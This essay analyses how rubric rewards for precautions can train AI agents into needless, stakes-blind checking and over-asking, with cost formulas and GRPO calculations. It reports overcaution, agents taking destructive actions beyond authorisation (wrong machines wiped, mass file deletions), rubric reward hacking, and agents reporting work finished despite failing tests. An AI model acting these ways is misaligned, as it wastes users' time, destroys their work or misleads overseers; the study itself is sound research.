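# How rewarding precautions on every task can teach AI agents needless checking

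## How AI agents are graded on the way they work

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a browser, over many steps. Developers train agents partly by scoring how they go about a task, and they give some of the credit for precautions such as making a backup, running a test, or asking the user to confirm. For example, one agent might rename a scratch file that nobody will open again, while another alters the live database that stores a shop's customer orders. If both copy the data first, both get the same credit for making a backup.

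An agent that learns from such scores may develop a habit of ritual checking, taking precautions at about the same rate whether the stakes are high or low. Many of those precautions would then take more effort than the harm they could prevent would justify. The agent may also start over-asking, which means referring decisions to the user that aren't worth the interruption.

A precaution is a step that serves to prevent, detect or undo harm and does not advance the task itself. The stakes of an action are how much harm a mistake would do, including how hard the damage is to undo. Backing up customer orders is plainly worth a few seconds, while copying a scratch file is not. Cases in between require weighing the time and effort a precaution takes against the harm it could prevent.

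### Rollouts, rewards and rubrics

Language models first learn by predicting text, which makes them fluent but not good at completing tasks. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach them that. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes behaviour like that in high-scoring attempts more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. In a coding task, a rollout includes everything from the first file the agent opens to its message reporting that it has finished, sometimes with hundreds of commands in between.

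The outcome is the simplest thing to score. If the agent had to repair a bug, the developers run tests on the repaired program and give a reward of one if it passes and zero if it fails. This takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute, but it doesn't measure how the agent got there. An agent that repaired the bug but also wiped an unrelated folder scores as well as one that left the folder alone, unless somebody wrote a test for the folder.

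A reward for conduct fills that gap by scoring the steps the agent takes. The score usually comes from a rubric, a list of items with a weight for each. For example, a rubric for the database job might give six points if the change works, two if the agent left everything else alone and two if it made a backup first. A rollout that meets the first two items but skips the backup gets eight points out of ten, or 0.8. With the backup, it gets 1.0. If the developers use the same rubric for the scratch file, a backup earns the same two points there.

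Training produces far too many rollouts for people to read, so developers use a model judge, a second language model that receives the record of a rollout together with the rubric and marks each item. The judge can easily detect a backup command in the record. Whether the backup was needed is harder to judge, because it depends on what the file was for, whether another copy existed and what the user would have minded losing. Developers are therefore tempted to write presence items, which give credit because something appears in the work, whether or not it was needed.

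HealthBench, a test of health advice, scores answers against rubrics. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document describing the model and its safety tests, OpenAI notes that longer answers have more chances to satisfy the items that earn points, even when the extra length doesn't help a patient or a doctor. The company therefore corrects for length. On the version of the test meant for clinicians, it subtracts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. HealthBench is an exam and not a training reward, but adding up satisfied items works the same way in both.

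The last step turns scores into changes in the model. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts, called rollouts. A rollout that scored above the group's average has a positive advantage, and training makes the choices in it more likely, while choices in a below-average rollout become less likely. A high score therefore has no effect if every other rollout scored just as high. On an easy task that every rollout completes, the scores may differ only because some rollouts included the backup.

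### Why developers reward care

Agents sometimes destroy things. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a programming model, warns that ordinary instructions such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can hide dangerous commands. The command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. In the version-control tool Git, `git reset --hard` discards edits that the programmer has not yet committed to the project's history.

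In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model. The investor Matt Shumer later reported that the agent had run `rm -rf` and deleted "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. Shumer acknowledged that he had turned on a mode that gave the agent full access to the computer. OpenAI had seen similar conduct in-house. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which a user authorized Sol to delete three remote machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them where it looked. Asking the user would have prevented the damage, but Sol picked machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone.

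Outcome rewards alone do little to prevent accidents of this kind. An agent that skips the backup usually causes no harm and finishes a step sooner. Practice environments also seldom include a customer whose orders can be lost. If skipping the precaution causes a loss in one rollout in a thousand, the other 999 slightly favour skipping it. Rewarding the precaution itself lets developers reinforce it every time the agent takes it.

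OpenAI took a different approach with the Codex models that power its coding agent, after noticing that they were more likely to attempt something destructive when they came across edits the user had made during a rollout. It added a simulated user to the training that made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and it rewarded the agent for not reverting them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025) describes this set-up for GPT-5.2-Codex. The company used it again two months later for GPT-5.3-Codex, and also added prompting to its command-line program so that the agent would clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

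This training rewards an agent when the user's work survives. The agent can protect that work by noticing the user's edit and working around it, by saving a copy, or by asking the user. It gets no reward for these steps in themselves, so backing up a file that nobody else has touched doesn't raise its score.

To reward the result, however, developers must build a situation in which something can be lost, and they must be able to check afterwards whether it is still there. This is easy when the thing at risk is an edit to a file. It is much harder when the precaution is a backup that would have mattered only if a disk had failed that night, and in such cases a rubric line about precautions takes less work. Also, if this is the only reward, an agent can earn it by doing nothing, because it then reverts no edits.

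### How often agents do damage

To see whether the training had worked, OpenAI built a test of how well a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. Higher scores are better. Four successive models scored 0.66 (GPT-5-Codex), 0.70 (GPT-5.1-Codex), 0.75 (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) and 0.76 (GPT-5.2-Codex), so the last gain was very small. The comparison includes no version of GPT-5.2-Codex trained without the simulated user, so the scores don't isolate the simulated user's effect.

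In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.88 for avoiding overwrites and GPT-5.6 Sol a slightly worse 0.83. One possible reason is that OpenAI tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompting that urged caution, but trained the GPT-5.6 family to work more autonomously without it. OpenAI also reports a stricter measure, which requires the agent to finish a challenging task and leave the user's data intact, and both models score 0.44 on it. If the two measures are shares of the same runs, the agent failed to do the task properly in about half of the runs where it left the user's data intact.

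Tasks designed to provoke conflicts don't show how often damage happens in ordinary work, so OpenAI replayed real coding sessions of its own staff with Sol in place of the older model. Sol took severity level 3 actions more often, though the absolute rates were low. These are actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. OpenAI attributes the increase to a mix of overeagerness and a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model assumes it may do anything not clearly forbidden.

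GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026, did much better. OpenAI tested it in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, sales and project-management software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and easily confused resources, but each could be completed safely. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of these tests and Astra in 0.0%. OpenAI then gave the models a confirmation policy, which told them when they must stop and get the user's approval. With the policy, the destructive rate also fell to 0.0% for Sol and the two smaller models in its family, but Astra still made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests and Sol in 7.4%. OpenAI cautions that a test with no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. In a new replay of internal coding work, Astra still overreached at times, but it drew about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above than Sol.

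Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, measured the same thing differently in a test described in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026. The agent takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects. Time is short and no human is available to ask. A second model simulates the computer system's responses, so nothing real can break. Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of runs. Anthropic graded it "ineffective" in a further 0.5%, because it refused before establishing that there was no safe way to finish the task, or gave up at the first difficulty without looking for a safe way.

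Anthropic shows the results for older models only in a chart. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of the card, puts the chart's totals at 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Each total includes both kinds of failure, so the 25.0% is not the rate of destruction alone.

Mythos Preview did worse in a second test. Anthropic's staff took records of real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut each record off just before the act, and let Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 choose the next step. A model judge then decided whether that step was destructive. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reads the chart as showing destructive steps in 18 to 25% of cases for Mythos Preview and 40 to 48% for Opus 4.6. These rates are bound to be far higher than in everyday use, because a model had already gone wrong at each of these points.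 Still, they suggest that the 0.3% figure partly reflects the choice of scenarios.

The problem has persisted in later Claude models. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to pursue a user's goals. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the September versions were less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, and the company released another upgrade in November.

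The "ineffective" grade in the Mythos Preview test matters for training as well as measurement, because training has to reduce both recklessness and needless caution. A trainer who tracks only the destructive rate can bring it to zero with an agent that never acts, while tracking only finished tasks may produce an agent that wipes machines 5, 6 and 7. Anthropic's grade catches only some needless caution. It catches an agent that gives up too soon, but one that made ten pointless backups and then finished the job safely would pass.

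## When a precaution is worth its cost

A backup is pointless if it costs more than it saves on average. Written as a formula, a precaution pays when

d × p × L > c

The chance that the action goes wrong is p, and the loss if it does is L. The precaution prevents a share d of that loss, from 0 for a useless precaution to 1 for a perfect one, though few prevent all of it. The cost of the precaution is c. L and c must be in the same unit, and minutes of people's time suit most agent work.

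American judges have used a similar test since *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), a case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor in 1944. The barge broke loose from its pier and hit a tanker while its attendant was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner's liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the injury. His formula has no d, but his judgment allows for it. An attendant on board could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose, because the men who checked its ropes would have ignored him, but he could have called for help before it sank. Hand therefore blamed the attendant's absence only for the damage from the sinking. He also noted that the danger grows in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that an attendant must be allowed ashore at times.

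The loss, L, is larger when an action can't be undone. If an agent overwrites a file that also exists on a server, the loss is the few minutes it takes to fetch the copy. If there is no copy, somebody has to redo the work, and nobody can recreate some things, such as a year of customer records. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues that agents should hold back more often, adds that an early irreversible step limits which corrections are possible later. The loss then includes everything that later goes wrong as a result.

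Irreversibility also changes d, because a check made after an irreversible step can reveal the damage but not repair it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026), a benchmark of when agents should refrain from acting, describes a request to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. Some agents cancelled the flight before discovering that there was no suitable seat. Looking for the seat first would have taken no longer and would have prevented nearly all of the loss.

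A backup makes an irreversible step reversible. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should behave, recommends backups before irreversible steps (OpenAI, 2025). It also recommends dry runs, in which a program lists the changes it would make without making them. Sometimes the agent can avoid the irreversible step. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the model offers to archive them instead so that the user can get them back.

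### A scratch file and a live table

Suppose an agent is about to rename a scratch file. It has a 1% chance of making a mistake, which would waste one minute of the user's time, and a backup would prevent 90% of that loss. The backup saves 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.009 minutes on average, or about half a second. If making the backup takes 0.5 minutes, it takes more than 50 times as long as the time it saves.

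Suppose the agent is about to change the live table that holds a shop's orders. The chance of a mistake is 2%, and a mistake would take 3,000 minutes (50 hours) to repair. A backup that cuts the repair time by 90% saves 0.9 × 0.02 × 3,000 = 54 minutes on average. Making the backup takes 10 minutes, so it is well worth doing.

These figures are invented, and a real agent can only guess at its own, but rough guesses are often good enough. Backing up the scratch file would be worthwhile only if the agent got more than half of its renames wrong, but backing up the live table would be worthwhile even if the chance of a mistake were one in 250.

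An agent can waste effort on important tasks as well as trivial ones, because high stakes don't justify every precaution. The first backup of the live table cuts the expected loss from 60 minutes to 6. A second backup that prevented 90% of the remaining loss would save an expected 5.4 minutes but take another 10.

### When asking the user helps

If the precaution is a confirmation request, c includes the user's time and attention. The user has to stop other work, read the question, work out what it refers to and answer, and the agent may sit idle until then. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) score this burden. Each question adds one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. They showed people pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Leaving out ties, people judged the higher-scoring conversation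 to be more effort in 75% of cases, so counting questions misses part of the burden.

Asking can prevent a loss only if the answer might change what the agent does. For a confirmation request, d therefore depends on how often the user would stop a mistaken action. Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder, there is a 5% chance that this is a mistake, and the mistake would take 200 minutes to fix. Asking a user who would always catch the mistake saves 10 minutes on average, which easily justifies a two-minute interruption. Asking a user who would catch it one time in ten saves only one minute, and asking a user who would say yes whatever the folder contained saves nothing.

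Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the same point mathematically. In their model a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to allow or stop it. The robot wants what is best for the human but is unsure how much the action is worth to them. Call that worth U, which is negative if the action does harm. If the human always decides correctly, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

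min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

where P means probability and E means the average value. For a robot that would otherwise have acted, the smaller term is the second one, which is the expected harm that the human's veto prevents. It is zero if the robot is certain that the action is good. It is also zero or less if the human's answer has nothing to do with U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

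The model assigns no value to the human's time, so waiting is never a mistake as long as the human decides correctly. If that time does have value, waiting is worthwhile only when the expected harm a veto prevents exceeds the value of the time spent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that even a robot that knew exactly what the human wanted could do something disastrous because it lacked a fact the human had.

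In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned this reasoning into a procedure for language models. The model estimates how well its best action would turn out if it acted now, and how well on average if it first heard the user's answer. It asks only if the improvement is larger than the penalty for asking. One test mixed an animal-guessing game, in which a correct answer earned 1 point, with medical diagnosis, in which it earned 10. A common alternative, asking whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed level, ignores this difference in stakes. Across all tests, the procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings.

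The idea of weighing a precaution against its drawbacks is much older than language models. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. It did nothing when the probability was low, went ahead when it was high, and asked the user when it was in between. The cut-offs depended on the benefits and harms of each outcome, including the annoyance of needless interruptions.

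An agent can often rule out a question without any arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues count a question as valuable only if the task requires the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or retrieve it with its tools. In one of their examples, an agent asks a customer to confirm which order they mean, although the customer has only one. Another agent proposes a replacement product, which only the customer can approve.

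### What counts as ritual checking

Checking is ritual only if an agent takes precautions at nearly the same rate as the stakes rise and many of those precautions aren't worth taking. An agent that backs up 2% of scratch files and 2% of live tables has a flat rate, but its problem is that it neglects the live tables. If a precaution takes so little effort that it is worth taking even on a scratch file, the right rate is close to 100% whatever the stakes.

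To measure this, researchers need pairs of tasks that differ only in what is at stake, which some benchmarks already use. For example, an agent could make the same change to a live table of orders and to a practice table of invented ones. The commands, instructions and difficulty should be the same, because a harder task raises p and so justifies more checking. The agent must also be able to find out which table it is working on.

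Suppose each task runs 100 times. An agent that makes a backup in 97 runs on the live table and 95 on the practice table is checking out of habit. If it makes a backup in 97 live runs but only 8 practice runs, it is responding to the stakes. No natural cut-off separates the two patterns, so reporting both rates is more informative than giving a verdict.

One backup of a scratch file doesn't show whether the agent would have acted differently if more had been at stake. The agent may even have had a good reason to make the backup. For instance, if its last two commands had failed unexpectedly, a mistake on the next one was more likely than usual.

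Other failures can look similar in a rollout's record. An agent may run the tests, see three of them fail, and report that the work is finished. That check was worthless because the agent ignored the result, and it would have been worthless even on a task where checking was essential. An agent may also stage a check for a grader, for example by writing a test that passes whatever the program does. A ritual backup, by contrast, does work, and the user could restore the file from it, but it wasn't worth making.

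Caution can be reasonable when the stakes are unknown. If an agent can't tell whether a file matters, it should consider the average loss over everything the file might be. A small chance of a very large loss can justify a backup, even if nobody turns out to need the file. We should judge a precaution by what the agent knew or could easily have found out at the time.

### Hard cases

If a backup takes a fifth of a second, or about 0.003 minutes, it takes less time than the 0.009 minutes it saves on the scratch file, so an agent that makes one every time is behaving sensibly. But the comparison must include the risk that the precaution itself goes wrong. In August 2026 a developer asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to back up their system. The agent mistook the user's profile folder for a misplaced backup and deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire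 profile directory during routine backup*, which relied on the developer's own account. If one backup in 100,000 destroyed something worth 3,000 minutes, the risk would add an average of 0.03 minutes to each backup, more than three times what a backup of the scratch file saves.

A folder named "temporary" may hold the only copy of somebody's work, so an agent that judges the possible loss by the name will sometimes badly underestimate it. Looking inside usually takes a second or two. The agent can list the files, see when someone last changed them and search for another copy. A backup is necessary if the folder holds a half-written thesis, but not if it holds old installation files.

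Companies sometimes make a precaution mandatory. A bank, for example, might require a person to approve every change to its payment system, even a spelling correction. An agent that asks for approval each time is following the rule, so its requests aren't evidence about its own judgement. The rule may well fail the cost test on spelling corrections, but the bank may value a record that an auditor can check. Zhang and colleagues leave such mandatory confirmations out of their count, and a measure of ritual checking should do the same. If the agent kept asking for approval in work that the rule doesn't cover, those requests could be evidence about its judgement.

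The hardest case is an agent that can't see what depends on a file. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a since-deleted Reddit post from September 2026, in which a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The agent was rebuilding a test environment, which sounds low-stakes, but the environment contained Windows junctions, folder-like links to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live project, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

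A simple command would have shown the agent the links and corrected its view of the stakes. A backup might also have helped, but only if it was stored outside the project's Git repository, because the deletion damaged the repository too and made the file history unrecoverable.

### Uniform caution as cheap insurance

Accidents like this one support an argument for taking precautions everywhere. Agents misjudge stakes, and an agent that decides case by case will skip the precaution when it mistakes something valuable for something trivial. A fixed habit doesn't depend on that judgement, though it adds a little work to every task, including those where the precaution turns out to be unnecessary. It also makes it harder for an agent to rationalize skipping a precaution, which matters for models that treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

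There is good evidence that agents misjudge when to hold back. Liu and colleagues gave 17 models pairs of nearly identical tasks, one of which the agent should complete and one of which it should not. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in only 59.5% of pairs. However, half of these tasks contained a problem by design, so we can't use the result to estimate how often a task that looks harmless in everyday work is dangerous. The insurance argument depends on that frequency.

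The share of valuable files needed to justify backing up every file depends on how long a backup takes. Suppose some of the files that look like scratch files are really worth 3,000 minutes each, and the chance of a mistake is still 1%. If a backup takes half a minute, backing up every such file is worthwhile when more than about one in 55 is valuable. If a backup took 10 minutes, more than one in three would have to be valuable. Uniform caution therefore works when the precaution is quick and effective, hidden high stakes are fairly common, and the agent has no faster way to find out whether the stakes are high.

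The argument for taking precautions as insurance fails when the stakes are clear. An agent that knows a table contains only invented orders gains nothing by guarding against the possibility that they are real. Small precautions also add up. An agent that backs up 200 real scratch files a day, at half a minute each, spends 100 minutes to save less than two. The argument is even weaker for confirmation requests, because users who get too many stop reading them and are then less protected by the ones that matter.

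As a precaution, doctors used to order a standard set of tests for nearly everyone about to have cataract surgery, a short and low-risk eye operation. In *The value of routine preoperative medical testing before cataract surgery* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2000), Schein, Katz and colleagues randomly assigned 19,557 operations at nine centres to go ahead with or without an electrocardiogram and blood tests. All patients still had a physical examination and answered questions about their medical history. Both groups had 31.3 complications per 1,000 operations. Two further trials had the same result, and the *3rd Guideline for Perioperative Cardiovascular Evaluation of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology* reports that across all three, with 21,531 patients, testing did not improve safety and cost 2.5 times as much. Yet the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2015) reported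 that among nearly 441,000 older or disabled Americans on the Medicare insurance programme who had the surgery in 2011, 53% still had at least one test in the month before. Some doctors tested far more than others, and 36% of eye surgeons ordered tests for more than three-quarters of their patients. Catherine Chen, who led the study, told KFF Health News that these patients "were no sicker or older" and that the pattern suggested habit. Chen said testing had made more sense when the operation took hours and required a general anaesthetic.

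## Why a rubric that ignores stakes teaches precaution everywhere

An AI agent can pick up a habit like the eye surgeons' routine testing, even from a rubric whose items all look sensible. The argument has four premises:

1. The rubric gives credit when a precaution appears in the agent's work.
2. The credit is the same whatever the stakes.
3. The reward charges little or nothing for the time and effort the precaution takes.
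4. Training makes behaviour more common when it scores better than the alternatives.

If all four hold, precautions spread to trivial tasks. Suppose two attempts at renaming the scratch file differ only in that one includes a backup. The attempt with the backup earns as much extra credit as it would for backing up the live table, and loses little or nothing for the extra half-minute. It therefore scores higher, so training makes backups of scratch files more common.

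Some published rubric rewards fit the first three premises closely. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. A model judge marked which rubric items each answer met, and the reward was those items' share of the rubric's total weight. The formula has no term for the stakes or for the effort behind an answer. It allows negative items, which give credit when something undesirable is absent, but every weight in their data was positive. If developers scored an agent this way, an extra backup could lower its score only by making it fail another item.

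Dividing by the total weight can even give a precaution more credit on trivial tasks than on important ones. A backup item with a weight of 2 is worth 0.2 in a ten-point rubric but only 0.05 in a forty-point one. If developers write longer rubrics for important work, backing up the orders table earns a smaller share of the reward than backing up the scratch file.

### How the credit moves the threshold

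A precaution is worth taking when d × p × L > c, that is, when the loss it prevents on average exceeds its cost. The agent's score follows a different rule. Let w be the credit for including the precaution, and let k be the fraction of its cost that the reward charges, from 0 if the step is free to 1 if the agent pays in full. To put everything in the same unit, count w as the number of minutes of saved work that would earn the same reward. If the reward counts losses in full, the agent gains by taking the precaution when

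w + d × p × L > k × c

or, rearranged, when

d × p × L > k × c − w

The correct threshold is c. Undercounting c lowers it to k × c, and the credit lowers it by a further w. Neither change depends on L, so the credit lowers the threshold as much for a scratch file as for a table of customer orders. The credit changes decisions about precautions that weren't worth taking, but not the decision to back up the orders, because that backup was already well above the threshold.

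The reward favours a wasteful precaution whenever the average saving falls in the band

k × c − w < d × p × L < c

If w is larger than k × c, the lower limit is negative, so the band includes every precaution that isn't worth taking, even one that can't prevent any loss.

The scratch-file backup takes 0.5 minutes and saves 0.009. If the reward subtracted all the time the backup takes, any credit above 0.491 minutes would put the backup in the band. If it subtracted a tenth of that time, a credit of about two and a half seconds would be enough. If it subtracted none, the backup would be in the band without any credit, because it saves a fraction of a second.

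The table below applies the rule to four precautions, with a credit worth one minute and a charge of one-tenth of the time each one actually takes. All figures are in minutes.

| Precaution | Average saving | True cost | Credit | Charge | Worth taking? | Raises the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backing up the scratch file | 0.009 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | No | Yes |
| Backing up the live table | 54 | 10 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
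| Making a second backup of the live table | 5.4 | 10 | 0 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Asking a user who always says yes | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | No | Yes |

The second backup of the live table earns no credit because the first already satisfied the rubric item. It still raises the score, since the reward deducts for only one of the ten minutes the backup takes. The reward would have to deduct for more than 54% of that time before the agent scored better by skipping the second backup.

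It is optimistic to assume that the reward counts losses in full, since many losses never show up in training. If the reward doesn't include the loss, d × p × L drops out and the agent gains from the precaution whenever w > k × c. The stakes then don't affect the score, so an agent that maximizes this reward takes the precaution every time if the credit exceeds the charge, and never if the charge is larger.

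### How strongly training reinforces the step

The threshold determines which attempt scores higher, but under GRPO, how strongly training pushes the agent towards that attempt depends on the other attempts at the same task. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines an attempt's advantage under GRPO as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. The worked examples below are original calculations, not published results.

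Suppose an agent attempts a trivial task eight times and succeeds every time. Each success earns 1 point. In four of the attempts, the agent also makes a backup, which earns another 0.1. Those four attempts score 1.1 and the other four score 1.0. The average is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the attempts with a backup have an advantage of +1 and the others have an advantage of −1.

Now suppose the developers worry that the backup item has too much influence and cut its credit to 0.01. The scores are 1.01 and 1.00, and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.005. The advantages are still +1 and −1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the credit.

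On a harder task, half the attempts fail, and making a backup doesn't affect which ones. With a credit of 0.1, two attempts score 1.1, two score 1.0, two score 0.1 and two score 0. The standard deviation is about 0.5, nearly all of it from the difference between success and failure. Attempts with a backup have an average advantage of about +0.1, and the others about −0.1. With a credit of 0.01, the averages are about +0.01 and −0.01. Cutting the credit therefore reduces how strongly training favors backups on the hard task, but not on the trivial one.

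A useful precaution can receive less reinforcement than a pointless one. Suppose the precaution on the hard task is a test that raises the success rate from one in four to three in four. Attempts with the test then have an average advantage of about +0.57, including the 0.1 credit. That is a little over half the advantage of attempts with the unnecessary backup on the trivial task.

Training therefore pushes the agent hardest to take precautions on tasks it always completes. Mistakes are usually unlikely on those tasks, so precautions tend to be least useful there. Easy tasks can still have high stakes. An agent can delete a customer database with one correct command, and a strong push to back it up first would be welcome. But a rubric that ignores stakes pushes the agent just as hard to back up a scratch file.

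Rewarding backups also lets easy tasks influence training when they otherwise wouldn't. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the AI company trained its first openly released model, says the training program discards any group of attempts that all get the same reward. If every attempt at an easy task succeeds but only some include a backup, the backup item makes their rewards differ. The group is then kept, and the model can learn only to make backups from it.

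Trivial tasks can supply slightly more than half of the average push towards backups even when they make up only 10% of the training mix. If the push is 0.1 on each hard task and 1 on each trivial one, the hard tasks contribute 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the average and the trivial ones contribute 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

### Whether behaviour follows the scores

Two pieces of work from November 2026 support the premise that training spreads whatever scores better. Reflection borrowed an equation from population genetics to predict which behaviours would become more common during training. The logarithm of the odds that an attempt shows a behaviour changes at a speed proportional to

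g × π × (1 − π)

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour and g is how many standard deviations its reward lies above that of the alternatives. A behaviour spreads if g is positive, declines if it is negative, and stays about as common as it was if g is near zero. In the worked examples with a credit of 0.1, g is 2 on the trivial task and about 0.2 on the hard one, so the habit initially spreads ten times as fast on the trivial task.

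Reflection fitted the constant of proportionality on a single training run. It then used a companion equation to predict how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs, and the predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. The company measured π and g before training began, using a few dozen groups of scored attempts. A developer could measure both for backups on trivial tasks to learn before training whether a rubric is likely to make those backups more common.

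Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a more general rule, which biologists know as the Price equation. For a trait visible in the output, such as a backup, the change in its average level is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait become more likely, which can happen even if the reward criteria don't include the trait.

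To test the rule, they trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from the user, which might be wrong, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test, and the equation closely matched the change. Following hints had increased the reward on average during training, so the models also followed hints that led to wrong answers.

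A habit of making backups could spread in the same way, and a rubric item that rewards the presence of a backup would make this easier. The comparison is imperfect because a model that can't do the arithmetic can't spot a bad hint, whereas an agent can often see that a file is worthless.

### Why the habit is hard to unlearn

As backups become more common, training penalizes each attempt that omits one more heavily. If seven of eight attempts at the trivial task include a backup, each of the seven has an advantage of about +0.38, and the one without a backup has an advantage of about −2.65. Once all eight include a backup, their scores are equal and the group provides no training signal about backups. This happens in about 92% of groups when an agent backs up scratch files 99% of the time.

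Deleting the presence item at this stage may not help. Attempts with and without a backup would then score almost the same, and by Reflection's equation, a behaviour that doesn't affect the reward stays roughly as common as it was. To reverse the habit, developers have to reward attempts without the backup more highly, and the agent has to produce some. Developers may have to supply such examples themselves or prompt the agent to skip the step. Training on other tasks could also weaken the habit, but the rubric doesn't ensure this.

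These results depend on dividing by the standard deviation. Some versions of the method only subtract the group's average. In the examples with a credit of 0.1, the backup is then worth +0.05 on the trivial task and, on average, +0.05 on the hard one. Cutting the credit to 0.01 reduces both to 0.005. The habit still spreads, but trivial tasks no longer reinforce it more than difficult ones, and developers can slow it by giving the item less weight.

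Yang and colleagues note that another method, GDPO, normalizes each reward component separately within the group. If the backup credit is a separate component, its normalized value is +1 or −1 on both the hard task and the trivial one, before any weighting of the components.

All-or-nothing scoring makes a small rubric item matter more. For one set of writing and planning tasks with about 22 rubric items each, Reflection gave a reward of 1 only if the response met every required item, and found that this worked better than averaging the item scores. If a backup were a required item, skipping it would lose the whole reward. On the hard task, the average advantage of a backup would then rise from 0.1 to about 0.58.

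### Objections to the premises

When a rubric item checks only whether the agent made a backup, a model judge should give credit even if the agent backed up a scratch file. The judge might withhold credit because the backup was unnecessary, but that would be correct only if the item required an "appropriate" backup. Credit would then depend on need, and the item would no longer be a presence item.

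Judges' mistakes don't tend to correct the problem either. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verdicts of five candidate judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models. All five gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit in 19.8% of its verdicts and wrongly withheld it in 4.4%. Even if a judge refused credit for half of the pointless backups, the effect under GRPO would be limited. In the trivial example, the average advantage of a backup would fall from 1 to about 0.58.

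A more serious objection is that language models already distinguish high-stakes tasks from low-stakes ones to some extent before this training begins. Their earlier training data contains many warnings about production databases and few about scratch files. A model might therefore back up 80% of live tables and 5% of scratch files at the start of this training, which is reasonable.

The flat credit gradually removes this pattern. Suppose training multiplies the odds of a backup by 50 on both kinds of task. The backup rate rises from 80% to 99.5% on live tables, and from 5% to about 72% on scratch files. Multiplying the odds by 50 again would raise the rate on scratch files to 99%. The model may still classify the file as worthless, but it loses the credit if it skips the backup.

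*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) describes a related effect in training on problems with checkable answers. Its mathematical analysis shows that a correct strategy can decline if it is less general than its rivals. Backing up only what matters is less general than backing up everything, and it also scores lower under a rubric that ignores stakes.

However, a strong enough sense of stakes would protect the model by making it very unlikely to take precautions on trivial tasks. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that appeared in none of the possible outputs could neither rise nor fall, whatever its link to the reward. If an agent backs up scratch files 5% of the time, about a third of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one backup for training to reinforce. At 0.1%, fewer than one group in a hundred will. The habit would then take much longer to start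 on trivial tasks, unless it spread from other tasks.

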